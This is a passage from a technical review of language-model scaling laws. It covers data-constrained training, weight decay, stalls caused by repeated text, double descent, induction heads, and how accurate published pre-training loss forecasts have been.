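| 3 × 10^18 | 350M, 6 epochs | 3.15 | 350M, 6 epochs | 3.13 |
| 5 × 10^18 | 700M, 5 epochs | 3.13 | 550M, 6 epochs | 3.08 |
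| 10^19 | 3B, 2 epochs | 3.14 | 1B, 6 epochs | 3.01 |

More than tripling the compute barely changed the loss with the usual weight decay, but lowered it by 0.12 nats with the stronger setting on the same text. When models saw each token only once, however, strong weight decay raised the loss at every compute budget. A recipe tuned for plentiful data can therefore be the wrong one for scarce data, and vice versa.

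The penalty also predicts that larger models should repeat the same text fewer times. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, confirmed this with 1 billion unique tokens. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they instead gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number on web text stayed near 4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Whether large models seem to tolerate repetition badly thus depends on whether the text grows with them. (These results are for repeating a whole data set; repeating only a small part of it can cause a temporary bump in the loss.)

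Chai and Xiong also used a grid of smaller runs to estimate how large a model a fixed amount of text can support. For 500 million unique tokens, their fitted loss was lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Within the range they tested, using more compute in any way made the loss worse. Kim and colleagues had less than half as much text but were still getting improvements at 1.4 billion parameters. Regularization probably explains much of the difference, though the two studies also used different text and optimizers. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay and expect their constants to change with it.

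The best weight decay also changes with scale, so a single stronger value is not enough. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, searched for the best settings at 110 combinations of model size, unique data and epochs. In their fitted rule, the best weight decay is about 2.5 times higher for a model ten times larger, and about 7 times higher for a model of the same size with a tenth of the text. With 100 million unique tokens and fixed settings, the predicted loss fell to 3.35 at about 10^19 FLOP, then rose with more compute. Retuning the settings and ensembling gave a loss of 3.27 at 10^19 FLOP and less than 3.20 at 10^20. Batch size may matter too, as *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that smaller batches can lower validation loss when the training text is repeated.

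### Redundant text and heavily trained models

A large data set can still contain little new information. In *Sub-Scaling Laws*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term "sub-scaling" for improvement that slows more than the usual law predicts. They trained over 400 models, from 20 million to 7 billion parameters, and attributed sub-scaling to redundant text and a poor balance between model size and amount of data.

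One study measured redundancy by grouping similar documents into clusters and calculating a density, which is higher when many documents lie close together. The Pile had a density of 0.64. Removing duplicates lowered it to 0.56, and selecting documents for variety lowered it to 0.47. Models trained on the denser text improved more slowly as the amount of training text grew.

This is plausible, because a near-copy of a document should teach a model little more than an exact repeat would. But selecting documents for variety also changes what the text is about, and different data sets have different loss floors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of redundancy. The paper's mathematical explanation is also flawed, because it sets the information gained from n redundant samples proportional to n^−α, which falls as n grows. Performance would then get worse with every added sample, whereas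 the measured curves show it improving more slowly.

The second cause is mostly the shortage of parameters described earlier. Chen and colleagues point out that Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters outperforms the newer Llama 3 with 8 billion, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts this, since it attributes 0.17 nats of the smaller model's loss to its limited size and only 0.03 to its limited data. Their revised law, which lets the strength of both penalties vary with scale, does predict well in their own tests. Its average error was 0.16 percent for runs of 500 billion tokens, compared with 2.45 percent for the standard formula, but it was slightly less accurate than the standard formula at 5 billion tokens.

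Chen and colleagues also argue that a poor learning rate or batch size can't cause sub-scaling, because it hurts from the start of training and doesn't slow later gains. This reasoning doesn't extend to every setting. In the weight-decay experiments, the best weight decay rose with model size, so a fixed value became less suitable as the models grew, and progress stalled.

New text can also bring less than expected when the model has already trained for a long time. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, studied this in more than 450 runs. They trained base models on D₁ tokens of web text, then trained them further on D₂ tokens. In some runs the second stage used computer code or mathematics. In others it used the same web data, after they had enlarged the model by copying its layers or widening them. The final loss followed

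L = A D₁^(−α₁) D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

A longer first stage gives the second a better start, but the exponent for second-stage data is α₂ − α₃ log D₁, so each later increase in data is less useful. This interaction was strongest for enlarged models. For a 100-million-parameter model with its layers doubled, leaving the interaction out of the formula raised the typical error on held-out runs from 0.0028 to 0.0078.

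The formula can't hold for arbitrarily long first stages, because the exponent would eventually reach zero and then change sign. But within the tested range, it describes a slowdown that depends on a model's training history. If a lab builds large models from heavily trained small ones, the large models' losses may flatten even though models of the same size trained from scratch would keep improving.

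### Testing for a shortage by varying the data

The direct test is to train models from scratch on different amounts of data, at the sizes where the curve is flat. If the loss falls substantially with more text, data was the bottleneck. In the worked example, increasing the training data from 20 billion to 80 billion tokens lowers the loss of a 10-billion-parameter model by 0.14 nats, more than increasing its parameters tenfold would.

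A lab with no more text can run the test in reverse by training on less data, which also takes less compute. Training the same 10-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens instead of 20 billion raises its loss by 0.23 nats, or about 10 percent, well beyond the usual variation between random seeds. If the original run had used 2 trillion tokens, cutting them to a quarter would raise the loss by only 0.04 nats.

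The size of the rise can also be used to estimate how much additional text could lower the loss. Cutting D to a quarter multiplies the data term by 4^β, so dividing the rise by 4^β − 1 gives the original term. With the refitted β of 0.3658, this recovers the example's 0.36 nats. But the estimate is sensitive to β, and fits to individual model sizes in the Chinchilla runs gave values from about 0.3 to 0.6. Over that range, the same rise implies a data term of 0.18 to 0.46 nats. Estimating β at the model sizes on the plateau requires runs with at least three amounts of data.

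Each run needs a learning-rate schedule that matches its length. If the models train on repeated text, the test should vary the number of unique tokens and hold the total number constant, so that every run takes the same number of steps. Weight decay then has to be retuned for each amount of unique text. Otherwise the runs with less unique text will overfit more, and the test will exaggerate the shortage.

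A result at one model size may not hold at another. According to the Chinchilla formula, going from one amount of data to another changes the loss equally at every model size. But Xu and colleagues trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens and found that the loss gap between a smaller and a larger data set widened as the models grew, even with strong regularization. A test on the smallest models on the plateau could therefore miss much of the data shortage that limits the largest.

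## Does loss ever stall over a range of sizes and then fall again?

Researchers have deliberately made loss stall over a range of model sizes and then fall again by repeating a small part of the training text many times. Clear cases in ordinary pre-training are much harder to find. When forecasting, a lab that mistakes a temporary stall for the loss floor, near which the curve stays flat, could give up on larger models too early.

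### Why a sum of power laws cannot recover

A little algebra rules out many explanations. Suppose that the loss is a sum of power laws in model size with positive coefficients, plus a floor. Write x for ln N and treat the floor as a term with an exponent of zero, so that L = Σ Aᵢe^(−αᵢx). The local slope s and its rate of change are then

s = −d(ln L)/dx = Σ wᵢαᵢ, where wᵢ = Aᵢe^(−αᵢx)/L

ds/dx = −Σ wᵢ(αᵢ − s)²

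On log-log axes, the slope is an average of the exponents, weighted by each term's share of the loss. Its rate of change is minus the variance of those exponents, so the curve never gets steeper. As N grows, the terms with large exponents shrink fastest, so the weight moves to the small exponents and the curve gets shallower, which makes it convex.

The Chinchilla formula is a sum of this kind if the amount of data is fixed or grows as a power of model size, so it can describe flattening but cannot describe a stall followed by a steeper fall. That pattern requires another cause, such as a threshold that only larger models cross, an effect that raises the loss over a limited range of sizes, or a change of training recipe partway along the curve.

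A negative term in the sum can also break the rule. The learning model of Zhao and Ren has one, but it shrinks faster than the main term. In one of their numerical examples, leaving out the negative term caused an error of only 2.6 percent in the excess loss at a size of 1,000.

Convexity can also be tested with three models whose sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, because the middle loss should not exceed the geometric mean of the outer two. Suppose each model is twice the size of the one before, and losses follow Kaplan's line except that the first doubling brings no improvement. The middle loss is then 2.7 percent above the geometric mean. If each loss has a standard deviation of 1 percent, the difference between the middle loss and the geometric mean has a standard deviation of 1.2 percent, so even a complete stall over one doubling would produce an excess of only about two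 standard deviations.

### A formula that allows breaks

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can bend in either direction:

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × ∏ [1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is the loss or another measure of performance, x is model size, data or compute, and the product has one factor for each break. The constants have these roles:

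- a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the slope of its first segment.
- dᵢ is the value of x at which break i occurs.
- cᵢ is the change in slope at that break. A positive value makes the curve steeper and a negative one makes it flatter.
- fᵢ sets how gradual the break is. The middle 80 percent of the change in slope takes a 1.6-fold increase in x if fᵢ is 0.1, and an 81-fold increase if it is 1.

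The factor is close to 1 when x is well below dᵢ and close to (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ) when x is well above it, which adds cᵢ to the slope. A stall needs two breaks: if the excess loss starts with a slope of 0.30, a c₁ of −0.25 lowers the slope to 0.05, and a c₂ of +0.25 restores it. The formula then has nine constants, one more than the number of model sizes in the Pythia family.

Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, so a close fit is weak evidence that the breaks are real. They instead tested how well the formula extrapolates. On a public benchmark that varies the amount of training data, it gave the best forecast for 69 percent of image-classification tasks and 75 percent of language tasks. No rival formula was best on more than 14 percent of the tasks in either group.

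Most of those tasks measure error rates on specific problems. Five measure the loss of language models with 17 million to 1.07 billion parameters, and the broken law was the most accurate on three of these. But an ordinary power law with a floor had a typical error of at most 0.17 percent on all five. A substantial stall in the held-out range would have produced a much larger error, so these curves are evidence against such a stall, at least as data grows.

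The formula's flexibility may not carry over to new settings. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the formula to predict accuracy on 66 tasks and supplied the true loss at each point. Its error was still around four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on new random seeds of familiar ones.

Caballero and colleagues also showed that some breaks are impossible to forecast. They trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers and found a sharp break at about 415 training examples, after which performance improved much faster. Although they averaged more than 1,000 runs at each data size, they needed results from training sets of at least 720 examples to extrapolate accurately. Even in a noise-free simulation, they needed results from sets of about 415. Measurements that stop well short of a sharp break contain almost no information about it, and repeating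 them doesn't help. An analyst whose largest model is in the middle of a stall has the same problem, because the flat stretch doesn't show where it will end.

### Memorization and double descent

In double descent, test error falls as models grow, rises for a while, then falls again. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) presents a general hypothesis about when this happens, based on effective model complexity, which is roughly the number of training examples that a model and its training procedure can fit almost perfectly. If this number is well below or well above the number of examples in the training set, raising it lowers the test error. If the two are close, raising it can increase the error.

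A transformer's loss can stall over a range of sizes and then fall again. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports double descent in translation models as their width increases. Memorization was easy in this experiment because one of the training sets was cut to 200,000 sentences and the models were trained for 80,000 steps without weight decay.

Ordinary pre-training is far from the point where a model can memorize its whole training set. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the refitted formula predicts a loss of 1.97 nats, or about 2.85 bits, per token. Storing the unpredictable part of its training text would therefore take about 57 bits per parameter, while computers usually store a parameter in 32 bits or fewer. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in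 scaling studies of language models, and suggests early stopping and stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, as possible reasons.

A model can memorize its training data when the data is repeated many times. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on only 100 million unique tokens, the loss rose at 200 epochs and fell again with more epochs. They excluded most of these runs when they fit their scaling law.

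### A stall made by repeating a little text

The clearest stall over a range of model sizes comes from Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In their main experiments, 90 percent of these tokens were new and 10 percent were copies of a much smaller subset of the data. They varied the size of this subset, and therefore how many times it was repeated, and measured loss on held-out text that contained none of the repeated text.

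Repeating a large subset of the training data a few times did little harm, and neither did repeating a tiny subset a great many times. The damage peaked in between, at about 100 copies for a model with 800 million parameters. At that point the model performed nearly as badly as one with 340 million parameters, even though the repeated subset was only 0.1 percent the size of the whole training set.

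The table converts their results into losses using Kaplan's exponent of 0.076, so the last column is approximate.

| Copies of the subset | Model size | Performs like a clean model of | Loss above the clean trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 | 800 million | 0.43 times the size | 6.7% |
| 1,220 | 10 to 100 million | 0.55 times the size | 4.6% |
| 1,220 | 1 billion | 0.8 times the size | 1.7% |

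With 1,220 copies, the models first fell behind the trend and then partly caught up. Between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, the local slope was about 0.088, steeper than the clean trend's 0.076. No sum of positive power laws can flatten and then steepen like this. With 122 copies, the models followed the trend up to 100 million parameters and then fell behind, with the dip centred at around 1 billion. On its own, this second series would have looked like a plateau with no sign of recovery.

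The damage was greatest where the training loss on the repeated subset approached zero. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a model in this range is just large enough to memorize the subset, but uses much of its capacity to do so. A smaller model can't memorize the subset, and a larger one can memorize it with capacity left over.

Training every model on 100 billion tokens gave the small ones far more text per parameter than the large ones. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reran the experiment with token budgets that grew with model size, for six sizes from 34 to 344 million parameters, and kept the share of repeated tokens at 10 percent. Loss again peaked at an intermediate number of copies, where it was 1.0 to 4.2 percent higher than without repetition.

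The most harmful number of copies fell almost in proportion to model size, from about 1,400 for the smallest model to about 155 for the largest. In a model family trained with 155 copies at every size, the damage should therefore be worst near 344 million parameters and shrink in larger models. Chudnovsky and colleagues did not train models large enough to test this. They found the same kind of peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated examples, so it is not specific to transformers.

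A loss increase of a few percent can be equivalent to a large cut in compute. At 344 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the worst run had the loss that a clean run would reach with 67 percent of the compute. That figure relies on a three-constant curve fitted to six clean runs, and Chudnovsky and colleagues consider the peak better established than the exact percentage.

Both groups chose the number of copies deliberately. Web text still contains near-copies after deduplication, but loss would visibly stall only if many of them occurred at a frequency that harms the models being trained. Neither group showed that this has happened in an ordinary training set. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated their results to models with hundreds of billions of parameters and predicted significant damage from as few as two copies, but they expected the real effect to be smaller because labs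 train such models on more than 100 billion tokens.

### Abilities that appear at a threshold

A stall could also end when models become large enough to learn something new. One well-studied ability that appears suddenly is continuing earlier patterns in a text, which transformers do with attention heads called induction heads. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier, these heads make "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs".

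Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. They measured how much earlier text helped by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a passage with the loss on the 500th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 over the same period. The loss curve has a visible bump there, which they call "the only place in training where the loss is not convex". When they disabled these heads in small attention-only models, almost all of the benefit from earlier text disappeared. For large models, the evidence that induction heads cause this benefit is mainly correlational.

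Induction heads normally require two layers, and one-layer models formed them only when Olsson and colleagues modified the design so that a single layer was enough. This requirement may help explain the lump in Kaplan's compute curve, which occurs where the best model changes from one layer to two. Among deeper models, the final benefit from induction heads was about the same at every size, so they give no reason to expect a stall at millions or billions of parameters.

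A family of short runs might be an exception. At 20 tokens per parameter, models with fewer than 125 million parameters train on fewer than 2.5 billion tokens, so they might stop before their induction heads form. But the tuned models of Porian and colleagues, from 5 to 901 million parameters, followed a smooth law. The researchers used small batches for small models, which probably made the induction heads form after fewer tokens.

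Induction heads may also partly explain why repeated text does so much harm. When 3 percent of the training tokens were repeats at the most harmful frequency, Hernandez and colleagues' models copied a passage as badly as models a third of their size trained without repeats. On ordinary held-out text, the same models performed only as badly as models about 15 percent smaller.

### How many thresholds make a smooth curve

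If models gain many abilities at thresholds, the average loss can still fall smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, or quanta, which a model either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm. They rank the quanta by how often they help with prediction and assume that the k-th one is useful on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1). If the loss on those tokens drops from b to a once the model learns the quantum, a model with the first n quanta has a loss of about

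L = a + (b − a) n^(−α) / [α ζ(α + 1)]

where ζ(α + 1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the excess loss is a power law in N with exponent α.

After a model has learned n quanta, learning one more removes about α/n of the remaining excess loss, where α is the scaling exponent. With α = 0.083 and n = 1,000, that is less than 0.01 percent. A stall and recovery would be visible only if a large share of the remaining excess depended on quanta that become learnable at nearly the same size.

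Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that works this way. It has 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law, and in each, a network must work out whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even. The loss on a single subtask falls suddenly once the network or data set is large enough, while the average loss over all subtasks follows a power law.

The pattern is less clear in real text. In the Pythia models, loss on a few tokens dropped at one particular model size, but loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret this as several quanta contributing to the same prediction. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quanta theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. Still, the theory shows how sudden gains in particular abilities can coexist with a smooth loss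 curve.

### Stalls during a single run

The fall in a model's loss can slow sharply during training without final loss stalling from one model size to the next. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) describe an abrupt slowdown early in training that they call loss deceleration. They trained six models, from 14 to 472 million parameters, and fitted the broken scaling law with one break to each model's loss against training steps. The break came between 4,600 and 6,000 steps in every model.

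They attribute the slowdown to conflict between training examples. After the break, an update that improves the prediction of some tokens makes the prediction of others worse. They measure this interference as

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

where Δℓᵢ is the change in loss on token i. If half the tokens improve by 0.10 nats and the other half get worse by 0.09, D is about 0.95. During the slowdown D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which alone makes overall progress ten times slower. The changes on individual tokens also became smaller, but that accounted for only a factor of 1.5.

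Deceleration affected larger models less. It generally began at a lower loss, and the loss fell faster afterwards, with the slope against training steps rising from 0.013 in the smallest of the six models to 0.035 in the largest. Every run's loss curve has a break, but the final loss improves steadily from one model size to the next.

Another kind of stall affects small models late in very long runs. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured the loss of Pythia models throughout training and found that it eventually started to rise in models of up to 410 million parameters. They link this to the softmax bottleneck. A model's output layer works from an internal state of d numbers, and if d is too small, the layer can't represent all the probability patterns in real text.

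To test this, Godey and colleagues froze several pretrained models and trained new output layers with a limited number of independent dimensions. Predictions became noticeably worse below about 1,000 dimensions, whatever the model's size. This shows that a narrow output layer hurts prediction. The evidence linking it to the late rise in loss is less direct. It is mainly that the output layers of small models degenerated at about the same time as the loss rose.

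This bottleneck bends the scaling curve at its small end. Godey and colleagues fitted a law to the Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters and extended it to the smaller ones, whose final losses were on average 8 percent above it. A line fitted to those small models would therefore be too steep, as it would be if they were badly tuned. The problem should matter less in compute-optimal runs, which use far fewer tokens per parameter. Pythia's 160-million-parameter model was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, nearly 100 times as many as Chinchilla.

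### Departures within model families

Mircea and colleagues trained six models that allow a direct check on convexity. The table gives the local slope between neighbouring sizes, calculated from the models' final losses. The last two rows add OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, which Mircea and colleagues included for comparison but did not train.

| Models compared | Final losses | Local slope |
|---|---|---|
| 14M and 37M | 3.88, 3.40 | 0.136 |
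| 37M and 78M | 3.40, 3.15 | 0.102 |
| 78M and 144M | 3.15, 2.99 | 0.085 |
| 144M and 285M | 2.99, 2.87 | 0.060 |
| 285M and 472M | 2.87, 2.80 | 0.049 |
| 472M and OLMo-1B | 2.80, 2.40 | 0.205 |
| OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B | 2.40, 2.03 | 0.086 |

Among the six models with a common recipe, the slope gets shallower with each increase in size, as a sum of positive power laws requires. The fitted constants imply that the OLMo runs were two to three times as long as the others. This change of recipe at least partly explains why a stall appears to end at around half a billion parameters when the OLMo models are added.

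Pythia gives better evidence of a real departure, because its models were trained on the same data for the same number of tokens. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven of them on about 10 million tokens of held-out text. The first six followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The seventh, with 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, did not follow the trend, and they left it out of the fit.

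This is weak evidence of a stall. It concerns a single model at the end of the measured range, and the trend was a power law without a floor, which should eventually predict too low a loss. Showing a temporary stall would require larger models whose losses fell more steeply again. Pythia includes a 12-billion-parameter model, but Zhao and Ren's best forecasts for the largest models, on LAMBADA, were off by about 6 percent, which is enough to hide a modest stall.

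The small models' losses rose late in training, which makes the Pythia curve harder to interpret. The 160-million-parameter model's LAMBADA loss rose by 0.29 nats between its best and final checkpoints. Three of the five small models in Zhao and Ren's fit are in the size range where Godey and colleagues saw such rises. These rises may have steepened the fitted lines and so contributed to the forecasts that were too low for the largest models.

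None of these families shows a clear stall and recovery under one recipe without deliberate repetition. Short or shallow stalls could have been missed, since most families have only a few sizes and one run at each. Caballero and colleagues also found that results generally vary more between random seeds when plotted against model size than against the amount of data. Convincing evidence of a stall and recovery would need several seeds at each size on the flat stretch and at least two larger models beyond it.

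## How accurate have forecasts of pre-training loss been?

The best published forecasts come within 1 percent of the measured loss, even for a model trained with hundreds of times more compute than the runs in the fit. These forecasts come from projects that carefully controlled their training recipes. Across published model families, errors of 4 percent or more are normal, and a few forecasts have missed by 15 percent or more. A loss 3 percent above the forecast could therefore be good evidence of a plateau in a carefully controlled project, but almost no evidence in a project with typical forecast errors.

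### Forecasts by large labs

The best-known forecast is probably OpenAI's for GPT-4. According to *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here c is the floor, and b is negative. The smaller models shared GPT-4's training method, and the forecast was for loss on OpenAI's internal codebase, which was not part of the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and reports that it was highly accurate.

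An extrapolation this long depends heavily on the floor. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, raising compute from 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP cuts the excess loss from 0.74 to 0.14 nats, so the floor makes up 93 percent of the loss at 10^24 FLOP. Extending the local slope at 10^20 FLOP as a straight line on a log-log plot would give a loss of 1.59 nats at 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.96.

Meta used training runs of 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP to forecast the benchmark scores of its flagship Llama 3 model, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3,800 times the compute of the largest of those runs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta first forecast the negative log probability of the correct answers, then converted it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted partly to older Llama 2 models. The predicted accuracy was slightly too low. This is only indirect evidence about loss forecasts,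 because an error in one step could offset an error in the other.

Labs also train some models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because a small model takes less compute to run after training. In one test of forecasts for such over-trained models, researchers used 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP of small runs to accurately predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. That model took about 300 times as much compute as the small runs combined and was trained on more than 640 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

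### Errors across hundreds of published models

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected losses from 485 pretrained models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. In their standard test, they held out a family's largest model, fitted the Chinchilla formula to the others, and averaged the formula's relative error in predicting loss over the last 30 percent of the largest model's training.

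The best error they typically obtained was about 4 percent. They regard this as close to the practical limit, because changing only the random seed can change the loss by up to 4 percent. Assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18 percent. A scaling law with a 4 percent error is much more accurate than that baseline, but too imprecise to detect a mild plateau.

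Choshen and colleagues also found that, other things being equal, models closer in size to the target gave better forecasts. But one atypical model can distort a fit that uses only a few, so for the same compute it was often better to train many small models partway than a few large ones to the end. In small families, using more compute did not reliably reduce the error.

The forecasts improved greatly when the fit included losses recorded during training as well as final losses, as long as it left out roughly the first 10 percent of each run. This seems to conflict with the advice to compare only runs whose learning rate has finished decaying, but when a family has only three or four models, the extra measurements may reduce noise more than they add bias. That trade is reasonable if the expected error is 4 percent, but less so for a team that hopes to get within 0.2 percent.

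Forecasts that started from a single smaller model and used the constants A and α from Muennighoff and colleagues had mixed results. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, a forecast from checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model was off by less than 1 percent. For Meta's OPT family, the error at 175 billion parameters was 37 percent when forecasting from an 8.7-billion-parameter model, 25 percent from 13 billion and 15 percent from 30 billion. A wrong exponent would produce this pattern, because its effect grows with the distance extrapolated.

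A lab can also start training the large model and extrapolate from its early loss. Choshen and colleagues found that a reliable estimate can require up to 30 percent of the full run. By then the lab has used much of the compute that a forecast is meant to save, although it could still stop a disappointing run early.

### Predicting loss on one data set from another

A lab that changes its training data would normally need a new scaling law. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that it can reuse much of an old one. They paired models of the same size and number of training tokens but with different training data, and related their losses by

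L₁ ≈ K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

where L₀ and L₁ are the losses of the two models, each on its own kind of data, E₀ and E₁ are the floors for the two data sets, and K and κ are fitted constants. The excess loss on one data set is thus a power law in the excess loss on the other.

They fitted these curves to models of 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They then trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each of six data sets, using 20 times the largest compute budget in the fit, and the curves still predicted the loss well. The exponent κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13, so when the excess loss on one data set halves, the excess loss on another falls to between 46 and 54 percent of its earlier value. Although these exponents are close to 1, straight-line fits extrapolated substantially worse. With only eight models trained on a new data set, using an existing law could give much better forecasts than fitting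 a new one.

The method depends on two floors, E₀ and E₁, that come from separate fits. As L₀ approaches E₀, the forecast for L₁ approaches E₁ regardless of K and κ, so an E₁ that is 0.05 nats too high eventually makes the forecast about 0.05 nats too high. If the fitted E₀ is higher than a large model's loss, the expression in brackets becomes negative and the formula gives no usable answer.

### Forecasts announced before the run

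Publishing a forecast in advance prevents researchers from adjusting it after seeing the result or reporting only the accurate forecasts. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has published forecasts in advance for several large runs.

Marin's clearest success came from a series of models called Delphi. The model card for *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* reports that the team announced a forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens, or about 10^23 FLOP. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2 percent of the final loss. Such a close match would be mostly luck if the random seed routinely changed the loss by 4 percent, the upper limit that Choshen and colleagues reported, so seed variation under this recipe was probably well below that.

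Mlodozeniec and Frei give a reason not to generalize from one success. They found that for four collections of runs, including Delphi's and Llama 3's, equally good fits gave extrapolations that differed by a factor of at least 14 in compute. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, a 14-fold increase in compute from 10^23 FLOP lowers the loss by about 4 percent, which is 20 times Delphi's error. The Delphi team may have used a fitting method that allowed less disagreement between extrapolations, or it may have been lucky.

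Marin's next forecast was less accurate. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (here, 16 billion of 129 billion). The team predicted a loss of 2.252 before launch, and the actual loss was lower. A plateau would have caused the opposite error, with a loss higher than predicted.

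A third test began in August 2026, during the training of a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, froze a forecast of its remaining loss curve using four smaller runs and five measurements from the first 3.84 percent of training. They compared it with Marin's official scaling law, which extrapolated from the same four smaller runs but used nothing from the large one. By 24 September the run had produced 14 more measurements, up to 14.6 percent of training:

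| Forecast | Information from the large run | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu | First 3.84% of training | 0.022 nats |
| Marin's official law | None | 0.058 nats |
| Li and Liu's method | None | 0.079 nats |

The official law was off by 2 or 3 percent on a loss between 2 and 3 nats. It was more accurate than Li and Liu's method when neither used data from the large run, so their advantage came from that run's early measurements. Li and Liu chose their scoring rules after two of the 14 measurements were already available. The errors were also measured early in the run, and a law that is inaccurate there may still predict the final loss well.

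### Predictors that use the whole recipe

Zhang and colleagues tested their language-model predictor, which uses a run's full configuration, on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Some of these models used up to ten times more compute than any run in the predictor's training set. Li and Liu repeated the test with TabPFN, a general-purpose model for predicting entries in tables, which needs only past runs as examples, without further training.

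The table gives average errors in nats on the larger models, for two public collections of runs called Marin and StepLaw.

| Method | Marin | StepLaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula, fitted by Zhang and colleagues | 0.0240 | 0.0440 |
| Chinchilla-type formula, fitted by Li and Liu | 0.0205 | 0.0257 |
| XGBoost, a method based on decision trees | 0.0325 | 0.0246 |
| Language-model predictor of Zhang and colleagues | 0.0168 | 0.0223 |
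| TabPFN | 0.0178 | 0.0227 |

The language-model predictor's error was 30 and 49 percent lower than that of Zhang and colleagues' formula, but only 18 and 13 percent lower than that of Li and Liu's. Zhang and colleagues fitted their formula to the best run at each combination of N and D, then tested it on runs with both good and bad settings. Li and Liu fitted theirs to the training runs as a whole and sometimes added a term for learning rate. Much of the language-model predictor's apparent advantage therefore depends on which formula it is compared with.

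XGBoost's results show that accuracy within the fitted range is a poor guide to extrapolation. On held-out Marin runs of sizes within that range, its error was a third of the Chinchilla formula's (0.019 versus 0.057 nats), but on the larger models it was less accurate than the formula.

For mixture-of-experts models, the choice of inputs matters more. Li and Liu found that the ordinary formula had an average error of 0.058 nats on the larger models. A formula that accounts for the share of inactive parameters reduced this to 0.035, and TabPFN reduced it to 0.019. A better formula in N and D can also help. *Predictable Scale (Part II)*, which introduced the Farseer formula, reports that it extrapolates better than Chinchilla's, and Luo and colleagues found the same in their experiments on code.

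### The record

These tests used different data and measures of error, so the rows below are not a ranking.

| Target | Runs used for the forecast | Extrapolation | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Smaller models with the same training method | At least 10,000× compute | Power law with a floor | Highly accurate, according to OpenAI |
| Llama 3 flagship | 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP | 3,800× compute | Loss on correct answers, converted to accuracy | Accuracy slightly underestimated |
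| 1.4B model, 900B tokens | Small over-trained models | 300× compute | Scaling law for over-training | Accurate |
| OLMo 7B | Checkpoints of a 1B model | 7× parameters | Chinchilla formula, some constants borrowed | Error under 1% |
| OPT 175B | Models of 8.7B, 13B or 30B | 20×, 13× or 6× parameters | Chinchilla formula, some constants borrowed | Errors of 37%, 25% and 15% |
| 3.3B models on six data sets | 20M to 1.7B parameters | 20× compute | Loss on another data set | Accurate |
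| Marin's 25B Delphi model | Smaller Delphi models | 300× compute | Scaling law, announced in advance | Error within 0.2% |
| Marin's 129B mixture-of-experts model | Smaller runs | To 10^23 FLOP | Scaling law, announced in advance | Loss lower than forecast |
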